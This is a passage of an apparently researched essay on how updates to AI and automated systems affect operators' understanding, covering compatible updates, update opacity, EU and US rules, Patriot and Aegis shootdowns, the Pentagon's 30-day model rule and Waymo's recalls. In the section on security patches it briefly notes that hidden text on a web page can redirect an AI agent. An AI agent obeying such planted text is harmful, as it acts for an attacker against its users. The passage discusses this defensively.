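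The comparison is harsh, though, because a model trained on 200 examples is weak and gets some answers right by luck. Few developers would deploy such a model and then multiply its training data by 25. Updates to a mature system may well score higher.

Ordinary training doesn't favour compatibility because the old version plays no part in it. The developer adjusts the new model to minimise a loss L, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct answer. Bansal and colleagues add a second term:

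L_c = L + λ · D, where D(x, y, h₁, h₂) = 1(h₁(x) = y) · L(x, y, h₂)

Here y is the correct answer, and 1(h₁(x) = y) equals 1 if the old model got the case right and 0 otherwise. D, which they call dissonance, penalises the new model for doing badly on cases the old one got right. Those cases count 1 + λ times, and all others count once. The developer chooses λ. Setting it to zero gives ordinary training, and higher values protect more of what the old model got right.

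When they raised λ, compatibility at first improved with little loss of performance. Beyond roughly the middle of the range, further gains in compatibility reduced performance more. They also tried training the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities, which worked less well because the old model was less accurate and its confidence was badly calibrated.

A developer can therefore often make an update somewhat safer for existing users with almost no loss of performance, but full compatibility may mean giving up some of the improvement. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners*, a summary of the research for general readers, acknowledges that this loss will sometimes be too great to justify. In those cases, users will need good explanations of how the model has changed.

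Bansal and colleagues doubt that developers can rely on retraining users instead. Developers may update the system too often for busy experts to keep taking lessons, a single update can change many things at once, and it is often impossible to summarise the changes in a form people can understand. Bansal and colleagues still regard the two approaches as complementary.

### Update opacity

A user who notices that the system has changed may still not know why. In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025), the philosopher Joshua Hatherley calls this *update opacity* and says it occurs when even experts who inspect a model cannot explain why the current version gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input.

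In Hatherley's example, a doctor enters a patient's details into a diagnostic system and receives a diagnosis. After the system is updated, she sees a second patient who is identical in every relevant respect, enters the same details, and gets a completely different diagnosis. She wants to know what changed, and a tool that explains how the current version reached its diagnosis won't show her that.

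A system can also vary between sites. If two hospitals buy the same system and each updates its copy on its own patients' data, the copies diverge, and a doctor who works at both may get different diagnoses for the same patient details on the same day. Hatherley calls change over time "diachronic evolution" and differences between sites "synchronic variation". Differences between sites also make it harder for operators to learn from each other, since a warning from a colleague at another hospital may not apply to the local copy.

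Users can't assume that the newest version is right, because adding training data sometimes lowers overall accuracy or worsens results for particular groups, and even the order of the training data can alter a model substantially. When an update changes a diagnosis, the doctor has to decide whether the change is a correction or a new mistake. Hatherley worries that tired users will defer to the latest version, and that people will take longer to revise their mental models when they don't understand the change.

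This prediction about slower relearning is plausible, but the box game does not support it directly. Its players adjusted to the new Marvin without knowing how it worked, because they only needed to see which boxes it got wrong. Understanding why a system changed probably matters more when the error boundary is complicated or results take months to arrive.

Compatibility would remove much of the doctor's difficulty. Suppose a system can give only two answers and an update is globally compatible, meaning that the new version is right in every case where the old one was. If the two versions disagree about a patient, the old one must have been wrong, so the doctor could accept the new answer without knowing the reason for it. But real updates are far from globally compatible, and she cannot tell in which disagreements the old version was right.

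Hatherley has two further reservations about compatibility. Preserving old behaviour can limit how far an update repairs a system whose performance has declined. Developers also need the right answers to calculate the score, and these are not always known. For example, doctors have no universally agreed definition of sepsis or test for it. Hatherley therefore treats compatibility as a partial remedy, alongside better explanations and reports of what has changed.

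One objection is that this holds machines to a higher standard than people, since doctors change their minds without telling their colleagues, and medical authorities revise treatment guidelines for reasons that many doctors never learn. Hatherley replies that a human expert can answer questions about the change, that small additions to an expert's knowledge rarely cause wild changes in judgement, and that one system can affect millions of decisions. Opaque changes by people also do harm. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, frequent, unexplained changes to advice on protective equipment left health workers confused and distrustful. Unexplained changes by people therefore don't excuse unexplained software updates, and both should be handled better.

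The pace of updating also matters. Hatherley contrasts occasional updates with continuous updating, in which new data constantly feed back into the model. If updates are occasional, a doctor can at least ask whether the system has behaved differently since the date of the last one, but with continuous updating she has no such date to ask about.

### How the EU AI Act treats changes

Regulators already restrict how companies change some systems after release, mostly to keep products safe and lawful. Any protection these rules give the operator's mental model is a side effect.

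The EU's AI Act sets its heaviest duties for high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, education and medicine. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. The original text of *Article 43*, as given in the European Commission's online edition, requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law, has since amended the article and delayed the high-risk duties. Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* gives the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 for systems classified by their use and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products.

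Schnurr (2026) explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that a modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage on the European Commission's site, gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider determined and documented in advance do not count as substantial.

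Schnurr shows how much this leaves unclear. A retailer that uses a high-risk system to rank job applicants might retrain it on the past year's applications, which could shift its accuracy for different demographic groups, or change the scoring weights through a settings page. The vendor might replace the language model inside the system with a newer one. Any of these changes could affect how the system behaves, and whether one counts as a substantial modification depends partly on what the provider anticipated at the start. A provider that describes its planned changes broadly may be able to make more of them later without a new assessment. As of June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines.

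In another of Schnurr's examples, which is more troubling for operators, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate each patient's surgical risk and another to watch for deterioration after surgery. The monitoring system sets tight alarm limits for patients with high risk scores and looser limits for the rest. The vendor of the risk system then recalibrates it on a larger and more recent population, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The change follows a plan declared in advance, so it probably doesn't count as substantial. But the risk scores now mean something slightly different, and the alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has updated the monitoring system. A nurse who has learned when to worry about an alarm would now have an outdated mental model of that system.

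Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) argue in *Update Opacity* that the Act is too coarse to solve the operator's problem. The Act can identify changes that affect a system's legal status, but many changes it permits also alter how people should interpret the system's outputs. The new readmission system, for example, would be more accurate and serve the same purpose, so a regulator might reasonably treat the change as routine maintenance.

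Schnurr suggests that the guidelines could support their criteria with numerical thresholds where feasible. A minimum compatibility score is an obvious candidate, though Schnurr does not propose one. It would help regulators catch some updates that improve average accuracy while moving errors to new places, provided they also looked at where the new errors fell.

The Digital Omnibus does require companies to share some knowledge of a system's failures. A company that substantially modifies another company's high-risk system becomes the new provider, and the text on EUR-Lex obliges the original provider to inform it about "known limitations and failure modes" where this is relevant to its legal duties. Operators need similar information, but this duty only requires the original provider to inform the new one.

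### Medical devices and cars

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical AI agree on changes in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. As Ferrario and Hatherley describe it, the manufacturer specifies the changes it expects to make and how it will keep the device safe and effective while making them. The manufacturer also monitors the device's performance in actual use.

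Such a plan limits what can change, but it doesn't necessarily slow the changes down. A manufacturer with a permissive plan could update a device every month and stay within the plan, even if the updates shifted errors to patients for whom doctors no longer check the device's output. The plan would fit the argument for compatibility much better if it also capped new errors on cases the device already handled correctly.

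UN Regulation 156 requires vehicle manufacturers to assess, before a software update, whether it will affect any system that regulators have approved. Manufacturers must also be able to tell the vehicle's user, before installation, what the update is for and describe any changes to the vehicle's functions. Unlike a conformity assessment, this requirement involves the driver. But a driver who reads that lane-keeping has changed may not learn which roads it now fails on.

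In 2025, Chinese regulators told carmakers to test driver-assistance updates thoroughly and obtain approval before sending them over the air to customers' cars. This limits the pace of change more directly than the other rules described here, because a company cannot test a new version on its customers and then replace it a week later. It also delays fixes for faults that drivers already encounter on the road.

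### Legal reviews of updated weapons

Delay is most harmful when an opponent is deliberately trying to make the system fail. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, two US Army lawyers, Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, describe a scenario in which the enemy puts tyres on its tanks and autonomous weapons no longer recognise the tanks as military targets. A software update could correct this, but it might have to reach the weapons within hours to be useful.

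US policy requires a legal review of all new or modified weapons. Reviewers consider whether a weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate, or belongs to a prohibited category. Under Army rules, if soldiers modify a weapon in a way that substantially changes its intended use or expected effects, the original legal opinion no longer holds and a central office must review the weapon again. McKee and Colclough argue that one central office cannot keep up with the pace of innovation seen in Ukraine. They propose letting lawyers in the field do initial reviews, and possibly having the central office approve a base system while regional commands review modifications to it. They also want the Army to decide when retraining an approved weapon on new enemy tactics requires a new review.

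Someone who favours slow change could reply that retraining a weapon to recognise disguised tanks may change what else it identifies as a tank. A crew that knew the old version's typical mistakes would not know the new ones, and the Patriot shootdowns show what can happen when a crew misunderstands what its system is about to do. But if the crew kept the old version, it would have an accurate mental model of a weapon that no longer recognises enemy tanks.

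Faster legal review would not solve this, since a weapon can be lawful and still surprise its crew. But when a weapon passes review, the lawyers can already recommend additional measures, including training. They could use that power to make sure a crew learns how an updated weapon behaves before relying on it, if there is time to teach them.

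## The view that operators can be prepared by training and information

Those who believe operators can be prepared think that many well-known failures of oversight happened because an organisation put people in charge of a system without teaching them how it fails, or changed the system without properly telling them.

Boeing equipped the 737 Max with MCAS, software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down if it risked a stall. Pilots could override it, but Boeing did not communicate the change to them well, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024). Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. US investigators found that the pilots on both flights, and on a third that narrowly avoided a crash, did not respond as Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis. The Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes*, an interview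 with Mica Endsley, adds that pilots lacked adequate training in turning MCAS off when it activated in error. Either better-prepared pilots or software that didn't activate in error might have prevented the crashes.

A message about a change may achieve little if people can skip it. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars because its controls did not do enough to stop drivers misusing the Autosteer feature. The remedy was an over-the-air software update that added more alerts and checks. Tesla gave drivers no training, only a written summary they could easily ignore. Kahn and colleagues want standards for what users must understand about a safety-critical system, and suggest that users may need to requalify when it changes.

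### Hawley's requirements for prudent use

Hawley doubts that people can supervise automation reliably, but he sets out three requirements for using it prudently, two of which concern the operators.

Users must first accept that the system is fallible. They should build trust in it gradually, and separately for each kind of situation. The Army has made progress on this since the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. Its training now includes incidents like those in Iraq, and instructors show trainees how to query the system to check its identification of a target.

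The next requirement is deep expertise, which trainees develop by working hands-on through "tough cases". Before 2003, the Army focused on certifying crews quickly so that they could join the duty rotation, and its own board of inquiry criticised the emphasis on "rote drills". Hawley describes the resulting crews as "brittle", a word engineers use for software that cannot handle unusual or ambiguous situations. Such crews are a poor backup for software with the same weakness, because both are likely to fail on the same cases.

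Hawley also rejects the common belief that more automation reduces the need for training. An operator who has to intervene needs to understand how the control algorithms determine the system's actions, and automated systems tend to be more complex than the ones they replace. Simulators help, but the extreme situations in which the operator matters most are hard to recreate. As of 2017, the Army had not substantially lengthened Patriot training, and its routine reassignments still took people out of the job before they became truly proficient.

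Hawley's last requirement is that developers let designs evolve as people try them out. The US military usually fixes a system's detailed requirements at the start, then develops, tests and deploys it in sequence, a process Hawley calls an "irreversible waterfall". Most serious evaluation happens near the end, when there is rarely time or money to redesign anything. Hawley says specialists in human factors can predict what kinds of error a system will cause, though not when, and are better at preventing those errors once a prototype exists. But if developers keep revising a system after it enters service, its crews have more to learn, which makes the need for expertise harder to satisfy.

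### Patriot and Aegis

The US Navy's Aegis system protects ships in much the same way as Patriot protects sites on land. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide interceptors towards them, and both can fire without a person's order. Kahn and colleagues compared the two to see how much an organisation affects the way people use a machine. The systems' modes match closely:

| Division of work | Patriot | Aegis |
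|---|---|---|
| A person identifies each radar track | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| The system identifies tracks | One automatic mode | Three functions that the crew can switch on separately |
| The system picks out threats and a person fires | Semi-automatic mode | "Auto SM" |
| The system fires unless a person stops it | Automatic mode | "Auto-Special" |

The Army and Navy prepared operators differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, and the training left crews inclined to trust it. Kahn and colleagues note that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was only in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the mistaken shot. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors work to identify a track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the equipment for recognising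 friendly aircraft might be malfunctioning, and described sailors' training as "a never-ending process".

However, the Navy's approach did not prevent a worse disaster. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. Aegis correctly showed a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft.

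The comparison is good evidence that two organisations can give their operators very different habits with similar equipment, but poor evidence that the Navy's habits are safer. Kahn and colleagues do not say how many engagements each system made or how many bad ones its operators prevented, so readers cannot calculate error rates from their study. The 1991 manual came three years after the Vincennes incident, so it cannot show how that crew had trained. Under its rules, sailors even had to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and they could not get the correct friendly reply, which is dangerous when the equipment may be faulty.

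Aegis crews can switch on parts of the automation separately, while Patriot's automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing. If Aegis crews do supervise their system better, the reason could be these finer controls rather than their training. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to train comparable crews differently on the same system.

### High-reliability organisations

Hawley, like Kahn and colleagues, recommends learning from high-reliability organisations, which perform consistently well in complex and unpredictable conditions. He takes the idea from the organisational researchers Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, and his examples include air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks. People in these organisations practise what he calls "intelligent wariness", paying attention to details and trying to catch small errors before they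 become accidents.

For example, a more cautious organisation might have rehearsed the launcher workaround that led to the F-18 shootdown, and discovered the danger before relying on it. It would also try out a software update before anyone's life depended on it.

Hawley does not think that Patriot units met this standard in 2003 or in 2017. He warns that people find it hard to stay wary all the time, and that several of the successful organisations had to build subcultures that often put them at odds with their parent organisations. The evidence is also open to selection bias, because researchers who choose organisations for their good records and then describe what they have in common can easily miss others that had the same habits and failed anyway. Hawley calls the Patriot shootdowns "normal accidents", sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that are inevitable in systems whose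 parts interact in unexpected ways. Wariness might make such accidents rarer, but on Perrow's account it could not eliminate them.

An organisation also has to listen to the people who notice a problem. In the Norwegian interview, Endsley advises managers to employ someone who understands the difficulties of supervising AI and can get management's attention. The Army had such a person in Hawley, but it did not act on his 1992 warning.

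### Endsley's ironies of AI

In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley (2023) argues that all of Bainbridge's problems apply to AI and that AI adds five more. The first is that AI is still not very intelligent, so people have to compensate for its shortcomings. Endsley was writing about the chatbots of early 2023, and AI has become far more capable since. But the other four problems get worse as AI improves, unless a system becomes reliable enough to need no supervisor.

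People understand a system less as it becomes more intelligent and adaptive, and this is the irony that bears most directly on updates. Engineers can read the rules of conventional automation, but a system that learns from data has no such rules, and even its developers may not know which features of a situation it relies on. Users have to build their mental models from experience, and they often get them wrong. When the system changes, perhaps without their noticing, some of that experience no longer applies.

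People who know their mental model is poor can compensate by acting cautiously and checking more. Endsley argues that capable AI weakens this defence too. Her review of 37 studies found that people's ratings of their own situation awareness were very weakly related to how much they actually knew. In a survey of Tesla drivers, 46% believed that Autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45% reported that they had become more complacent. Both can be true of the same driver, who has more time to look around but does not always use it. She is at risk if she cannot tell when her awareness is poor.

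The remaining two ironies concern judging the AI's output. The limitations and biases of a more intelligent system are harder to see. People also tend to start from its recommendation and look for reasons to agree or disagree, so their judgement is not an independent check. The other irony is that when an AI communicates in fluent everyday language, it removes cues people use to judge information, such as its source, how recent it is, and whether other data conflict with it.

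### What Endsley proposes

Endsley wants AI systems to give explanations that help people form a mental model over time, but she thinks explanations are of limited use to someone who has to act at once. For fast-moving work, she prefers displays that show in real time what information the system has taken in, how it interprets that information, what it expects to happen and what it will do next. The displays would also show the system's current mode, its confidence, how well it is performing, and whether it can handle upcoming situations.

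A display of this kind could partly make up for an outdated mental model. Suppose an update makes the hospital's readmission system worse with elderly patients. If the screen showed low confidence for those patients, the doctor would know to check them, even if nobody had told her about the update.

But this only works if the system can detect its own limits, an ability Endsley lists among those developers still need to build. A system that has become worse with elderly patients might show the same high confidence as before, and its display would then support the doctor's old, mistaken trust.

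She also proposes training operators both to do the task without the AI and to understand and work with it. They would need refresher courses to learn how the AI has changed. Before deploying each changed version, developers would test whether actual users notice its unexpected behaviour and react appropriately. They would measure the users' situation awareness and trust as well as the system's performance.

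Testing with users would make it much harder to release a new version every week. To that extent, Endsley's approach requires the slow pace of change that Bansal and colleagues' work supports. But under Endsley's approach, a developer could still make an incompatible update, as long as the operators had a chance to learn it first.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act turns much of this view into law. As adopted in 2024, Article 4 required organisations that provide or use AI systems to take measures, from February 2025, to give their staff "a sufficient level of AI literacy". In November 2025, the European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal sought to replace this with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage such measures. Legislators revised the proposal before it became law, so the 2024 wording may not describe employers' current duties. Neither the 2024 wording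 nor the Commission's proposal mentions retraining people when a system changes. Under the 2024 wording, one could argue that knowledge of an old version is no longer "sufficient", but a general course on AI might also satisfy the duty.

The rules for high-risk systems are more specific, though the Digital Omnibus has delayed them until at least December 2027. In the 2024 text, three articles divide the work of preparing the operator:

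- **Article 13** requires the provider to supply instructions for use that are complete, correct and clear. They must describe the system's accuracy, its limitations, and known circumstances that may create risks.
- **Article 14** requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and remain aware of automation bias.
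- **Article 26** requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority".

Article 13 comes closest to requiring a notice of change. The instructions must list any changes to the system and its performance that the provider planned at the time of the first conformity assessment. If the developer planned to retrain the readmission system every year, the hospital would know that from the start. But the article does not expressly require anyone to tell the doctor when the retraining happens or which patients it affects. If the system's accuracy changes, the old instructions are no longer correct, so the provider would presumably have to revise them. The doctor would still depend on the hospital to pass on the new version.

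Articles 14 and 26 do not mention retraining either. The best argument that they require it is that oversight has to be effective for as long as the system is in use, and a doctor who knows only last year's version no longer understands the current system's limitations. A court or regulator could well accept this, but a hospital that trained its staff once could point out that the text sets no date for retraining. The UN's rule on vehicle software is more direct about notifying users.

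### What the US weapons directive requires

The US policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is more detailed about training. Under its January 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, the military services must certify that operators have trained in a system's capabilities and in how to use it. They must also review the training periodically to ensure that operators and commanders understand the system's functioning and limitations under realistic conditions. The interface must clearly show which actions the operator needs to perform and which the system will perform, information that might have saved the F-18.

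Horowitz (2025), whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which people may exercise before they launch the weapon. The directive therefore does not demand a person in the loop. Horowitz gives the example of a future missile that uses AI to look for its target and that nobody can overrule in flight. Its operator can use her mental model only before she fires, so alertness afterwards cannot make up for poor preparation.

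When a system changes after its initial operational testing, the Pentagon's directive requires further testing to ensure that critical safety features still work. Testers must also identify any new operating states, which the crew may need to learn. But no clause expressly requires anyone to tell the crew about them or retrain it. The periodic reviews of training might catch the change, but the directive does not tie their timing to updates. It also requires tests of whether developers can rapidly reprogram an AI system's algorithms on new data, without explicitly requiring that crew training keep pace.

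The directive has a stronger safeguard for major changes. If a new version of an approved autonomous weapon differs substantially from the old one, senior officials must review it again and, before it enters service, verify that adequate training is available and that operators and commanders use it. But the directive exempts operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target equipment and not people. The Navy's Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, is one such system. Operators of these weapons have very little time to correct a mistaken belief about what the system will do. The general training duties still apply, but an update does not trigger the senior officials' review. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for other weapons in cases of urgent military need.

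The 2023 text may no longer describe what the Pentagon requires. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, and a review every year after that, to keep pace with AI's capabilities. Later that month, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary about the risks of a hasty revision. He asked what the Pentagon would do to reduce those risks if the new version sped up deployment, compressed testing, or limited operators' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). With less testing, a crew would be more likely to discover a new operating state for itself in combat.

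## The view that frequent updates and automatic recovery are safer

A system that is left alone gets worse over time because the hospitals, roads and battlefields where it is used change. On this view, an outdated system is often more dangerous than an operator whose understanding of it is out of date. Developers should therefore fix faults as soon as they can, and build the system to fail safely even when nobody watching it understands the new version.

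### How an unchanged system gets worse

Dataset shift is a mismatch between the data developers used to build a system and the data it receives in use, and it makes the system perform worse. Hatherley gives several medical examples. A hospital may replace its records software, so the same information arrives in a different format and the model interprets it incorrectly. Wealthier people may move into a poor district and bring a different pattern of illness. After a celebrity reveals she has a rare disease, many more people may ask doctors about it, so a model trained when few did is now applied to a different mix of patients.

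Dataset shift can move a system's error boundary even if the software hasn't changed. Suppose the readmission system is reliable for elderly patients, most of whom go home to relatives. Then a block of retirement flats opens nearby, and the hospital starts to see many elderly people who live alone. The system may now be wrong about many of them, and the doctor gets no warning because there was no software update to announce. Leaving the software unchanged keeps her mental model accurate only while the patients and their records stay much the same.

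Developers can respond in three ways, which Hatherley calls conventional, dynamic and continuous updating. Under conventional updating, they change the system occasionally, usually after a user complains or an audit finds a problem. Dynamic updating adds constant monitoring of performance, but each update is still a separate event. Continuous updating constantly feeds new data back into the model, and is meant to improve it as well as prevent decline.

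Dataset shift is a good argument against conventional updating, since months may pass before anybody notices that the system has got worse. It is a weaker argument for continuous updating, because a hospital that used dynamic updating could detect the decline just as early and still tell the doctor which day the system changed. Continuous updating can also introduce errors. If the support programme works, many high-risk patients who join it will stay out of hospital, and a model that keeps learning from the results may start to rate such patients as low-risk.

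Security flaws are more urgent than ordinary errors because attackers search for them and can exploit them in thousands of places at once, whereas an ordinary error does harm only when a case happens to trigger it. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm disrupted hospitals across England through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. A hospital that delayed such a patch until it had retrained its doctors would be taking on more risk than it avoided, particularly as many patches change nothing the doctors would notice. Developers can often release these patches separately from changes to the model. Separating them is harder when the flaw is in the model itself. For example, hidden text on a web page can redirect an AI agent, and the fix may be more training, which can alter the agent's other behaviour.

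### The Pentagon's 30-day rule

The Department of War (2026), as the US Department of Defense now calls itself, made a military case for speed in a 9 January memorandum by its secretary, Pete Hegseth. He describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and argues that commercial models are improving too quickly for the department to work with models that are months or years old. He orders the department's AI office to arrange for users to get the latest models within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. He also wants the department to try AI tools in the field, gather feedback within days, and push updates "faster than the enemy can adapt".

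Hegseth accepts that moving fast carries risks, but writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wants to eliminate "blockers" in areas including testing and certification, and creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The training rules in the directive on autonomous weapons are departmental policy, so the board could presumably waive those too.

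The argument is strongest when an opponent causes the dataset shift on purpose, as the enemy did by putting tyres on its tanks. The longer a weapon goes without an update, the more time both its crew and the enemy have to learn its error boundary, so the stability that helps the crew also helps the enemy. The argument applies much less to most of the department's office work, where no opponent is trying to make the software fail.

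Operators appear in the memorandum mainly as people who receive AI tools and send back feedback. Hegseth tells the services to develop tactics alongside the technology and to plan for hiring and developing AI talent. He does not mention retraining operators when a model changes, telling them what is different, or restoring the previous version if the new one does worse. The memorandum has a classified annex, so the public text may not be the whole policy. Existing duties also formally remain. According to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy*, Hegseth did not explicitly rescind the department's preference for meaningful human control, which could leave commanders to interpret it in different ways.

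Retraining everybody would be a huge task. GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial AI models, had more than two million users in one week (Graham, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, September 2026). A clerk who uses it to draft letters can probably cope with a new model every month, but an unfamiliar error is more serious for an officer using an agent to help plan a strike. The memorandum also orders the development of agents for battle management, up to "kill chain execution".

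The department has not always moved as fast as Hegseth would like. OpenAI expected ChatGPT to join the platform in early July, according to *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026). It arrived on 31 August after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). ChatGPT was a new product on the platform, so the delay does not show how quickly the department updates models it already uses.

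### Recovery that does not wait for the operator

Frequent updates will sometimes introduce faults, so people who favour them need the system to be able to recover without an operator working out what went wrong.

One method is rollback, which means restoring an earlier version. Developers keep the old version ready, watch the error rate after each release, and switch back if it rises. They don't have to know why the new version failed, and the operators get back a system they already understand. But rollback depends on measuring the right thing soon enough. If the hospital judges its system by readmissions, it may take weeks to learn that Monday's update was a mistake. Rollback also brings back the old version's faults, including any security flaw that the update fixed, and it cannot undo what the system has already done, such as sending an email. The switch can also go wrong, as it did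 in 2012 for the trading firm Knight Capital, whose attempt at rollback increased its losses.

Automatic fallback passes the task to a simpler or separate system. If the readmission model stopped responding, for example, the hospital's software could enrol every patient with three admissions in the past year until engineers repaired it. The rule is crude, but staff can understand it in a minute. Fallback works well for failures that are easy to detect, such as a crash or a missing data feed. It does not help when the model makes confident but wrong predictions about elderly patients, because nothing triggers the switch.

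Some machines can also stop on their own. By the industry's definition, a self-driving car with Level 4 automation must handle its own failures and come to a safe stop without expecting a driver to take over, though it may work only in certain areas or conditions. Several companies told Senator Edward J. Markey's office, for its report *Remote Back Seat Operators*, that their cars are often designed to reach a "minimal risk condition" if they cannot contact remote staff in time. This typically means pulling over.

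### Waymo's safety record

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, is the best large-scale test of this approach. Its cars carry passengers without a human driver, and it has repeatedly changed their software in response to failures on the road.

Waymo's remote staff are not on-the-loop operators in the usual sense. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), they do not continuously monitor any car, but answer specific questions from a car's software, which can use or reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. Waymo therefore relies on software for much of the work of detecting trouble, which human supervisors do badly. But the software will not request help with a problem it has not detected. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much the cars depend on this help, because all seven companies that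 Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene.

Waymo calculates that through June 2026 its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas (0.67 per million miles against 3.77). The reduction for crashes with serious or fatal injuries was 95%. These are the company's own figures, and it adjusted the human rate upwards because drivers do not report every crash. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller reduction, with 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile across four cities between 2021 and 2024, but a higher rate than human drivers in one of them, Austin.

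These figures are strong evidence that an automated system can do better than human drivers even when no one supervises it constantly. They are much weaker evidence for frequent updating, because they compare Waymo with human drivers and not with a Waymo fleet that changed more slowly. They also cover only surface streets and count only crashes, so they exclude incidents in which a car blocks an ambulance or drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

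### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

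The cars were designed to treat a junction with a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But sometimes a car sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo explains in its own account, reprinted by CleanTechnica as *Autonomously Navigating the Real World* (CleanTechnica, 2025), that the blackout caused a spike in these requests and a backlog of unanswered ones. If the company had about 70 people on duty, as it did two months later, there were more than 20 stalled cars per person.

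Stopping to ask for help is a sensible precaution when one car has an unusual problem, but when the whole fleet has the same problem at once, every car needs the same few people and the stopped cars block the streets. Engineers who test a fallback on one car at a time could easily miss this. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), the engineer Philip Koopman argued that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake.

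Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo had its cars pull over and park, then announced a fleetwide update that would let them cross dark junctions "more decisively". Frequent updates are most useful in cases like this, because every car can benefit from problems encountered on a single night. However, a car that requests confirmation less often gives people fewer chances to catch its mistakes.

### Fixes that did not hold

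Waymo's school-bus problem shows how hard it can be to tell whether a quick fix has worked. In October 2025 the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Georgia failed to stop properly for a school bus with flashing lights. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that Waymo updated its software on 17 November and believed its cars now handled such situations better than human drivers. It therefore declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

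On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to the federal accident investigators' report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026), the car's software then sent remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A remote worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, and nobody was hurt. Supporters of automation could fairly point out that the car had stopped and a person gave the wrong answer, but the car also followed that answer. When Markey questioned the companies the next month, they assured him that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

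In November 2026 NHTSA opened another inquiry to determine whether the update had failed. Most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the fix was in place, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

A similar sequence occurred on freeways. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes how Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026, filed a recall in June over more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones, and later resumed service. Between 1 October and 9 November, its cars were involved in 11 more closed-lane incidents, again without collisions or injuries. California barred its driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere. It recalled its fleet of 4,488 cars, but at the end of November it still had no lasting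 remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

Keeping cars off freeways is a good example of recovery without diagnosis, because it works even though Waymo's engineers have not finished the repair. But the decision was not automatic, since it followed an order from a regulator. In Austin, the school district kept reporting violations with the help of cameras on its buses. Fast updating makes a system safer only if somebody checks that each fix has worked, and in both cases outsiders did much of the checking.

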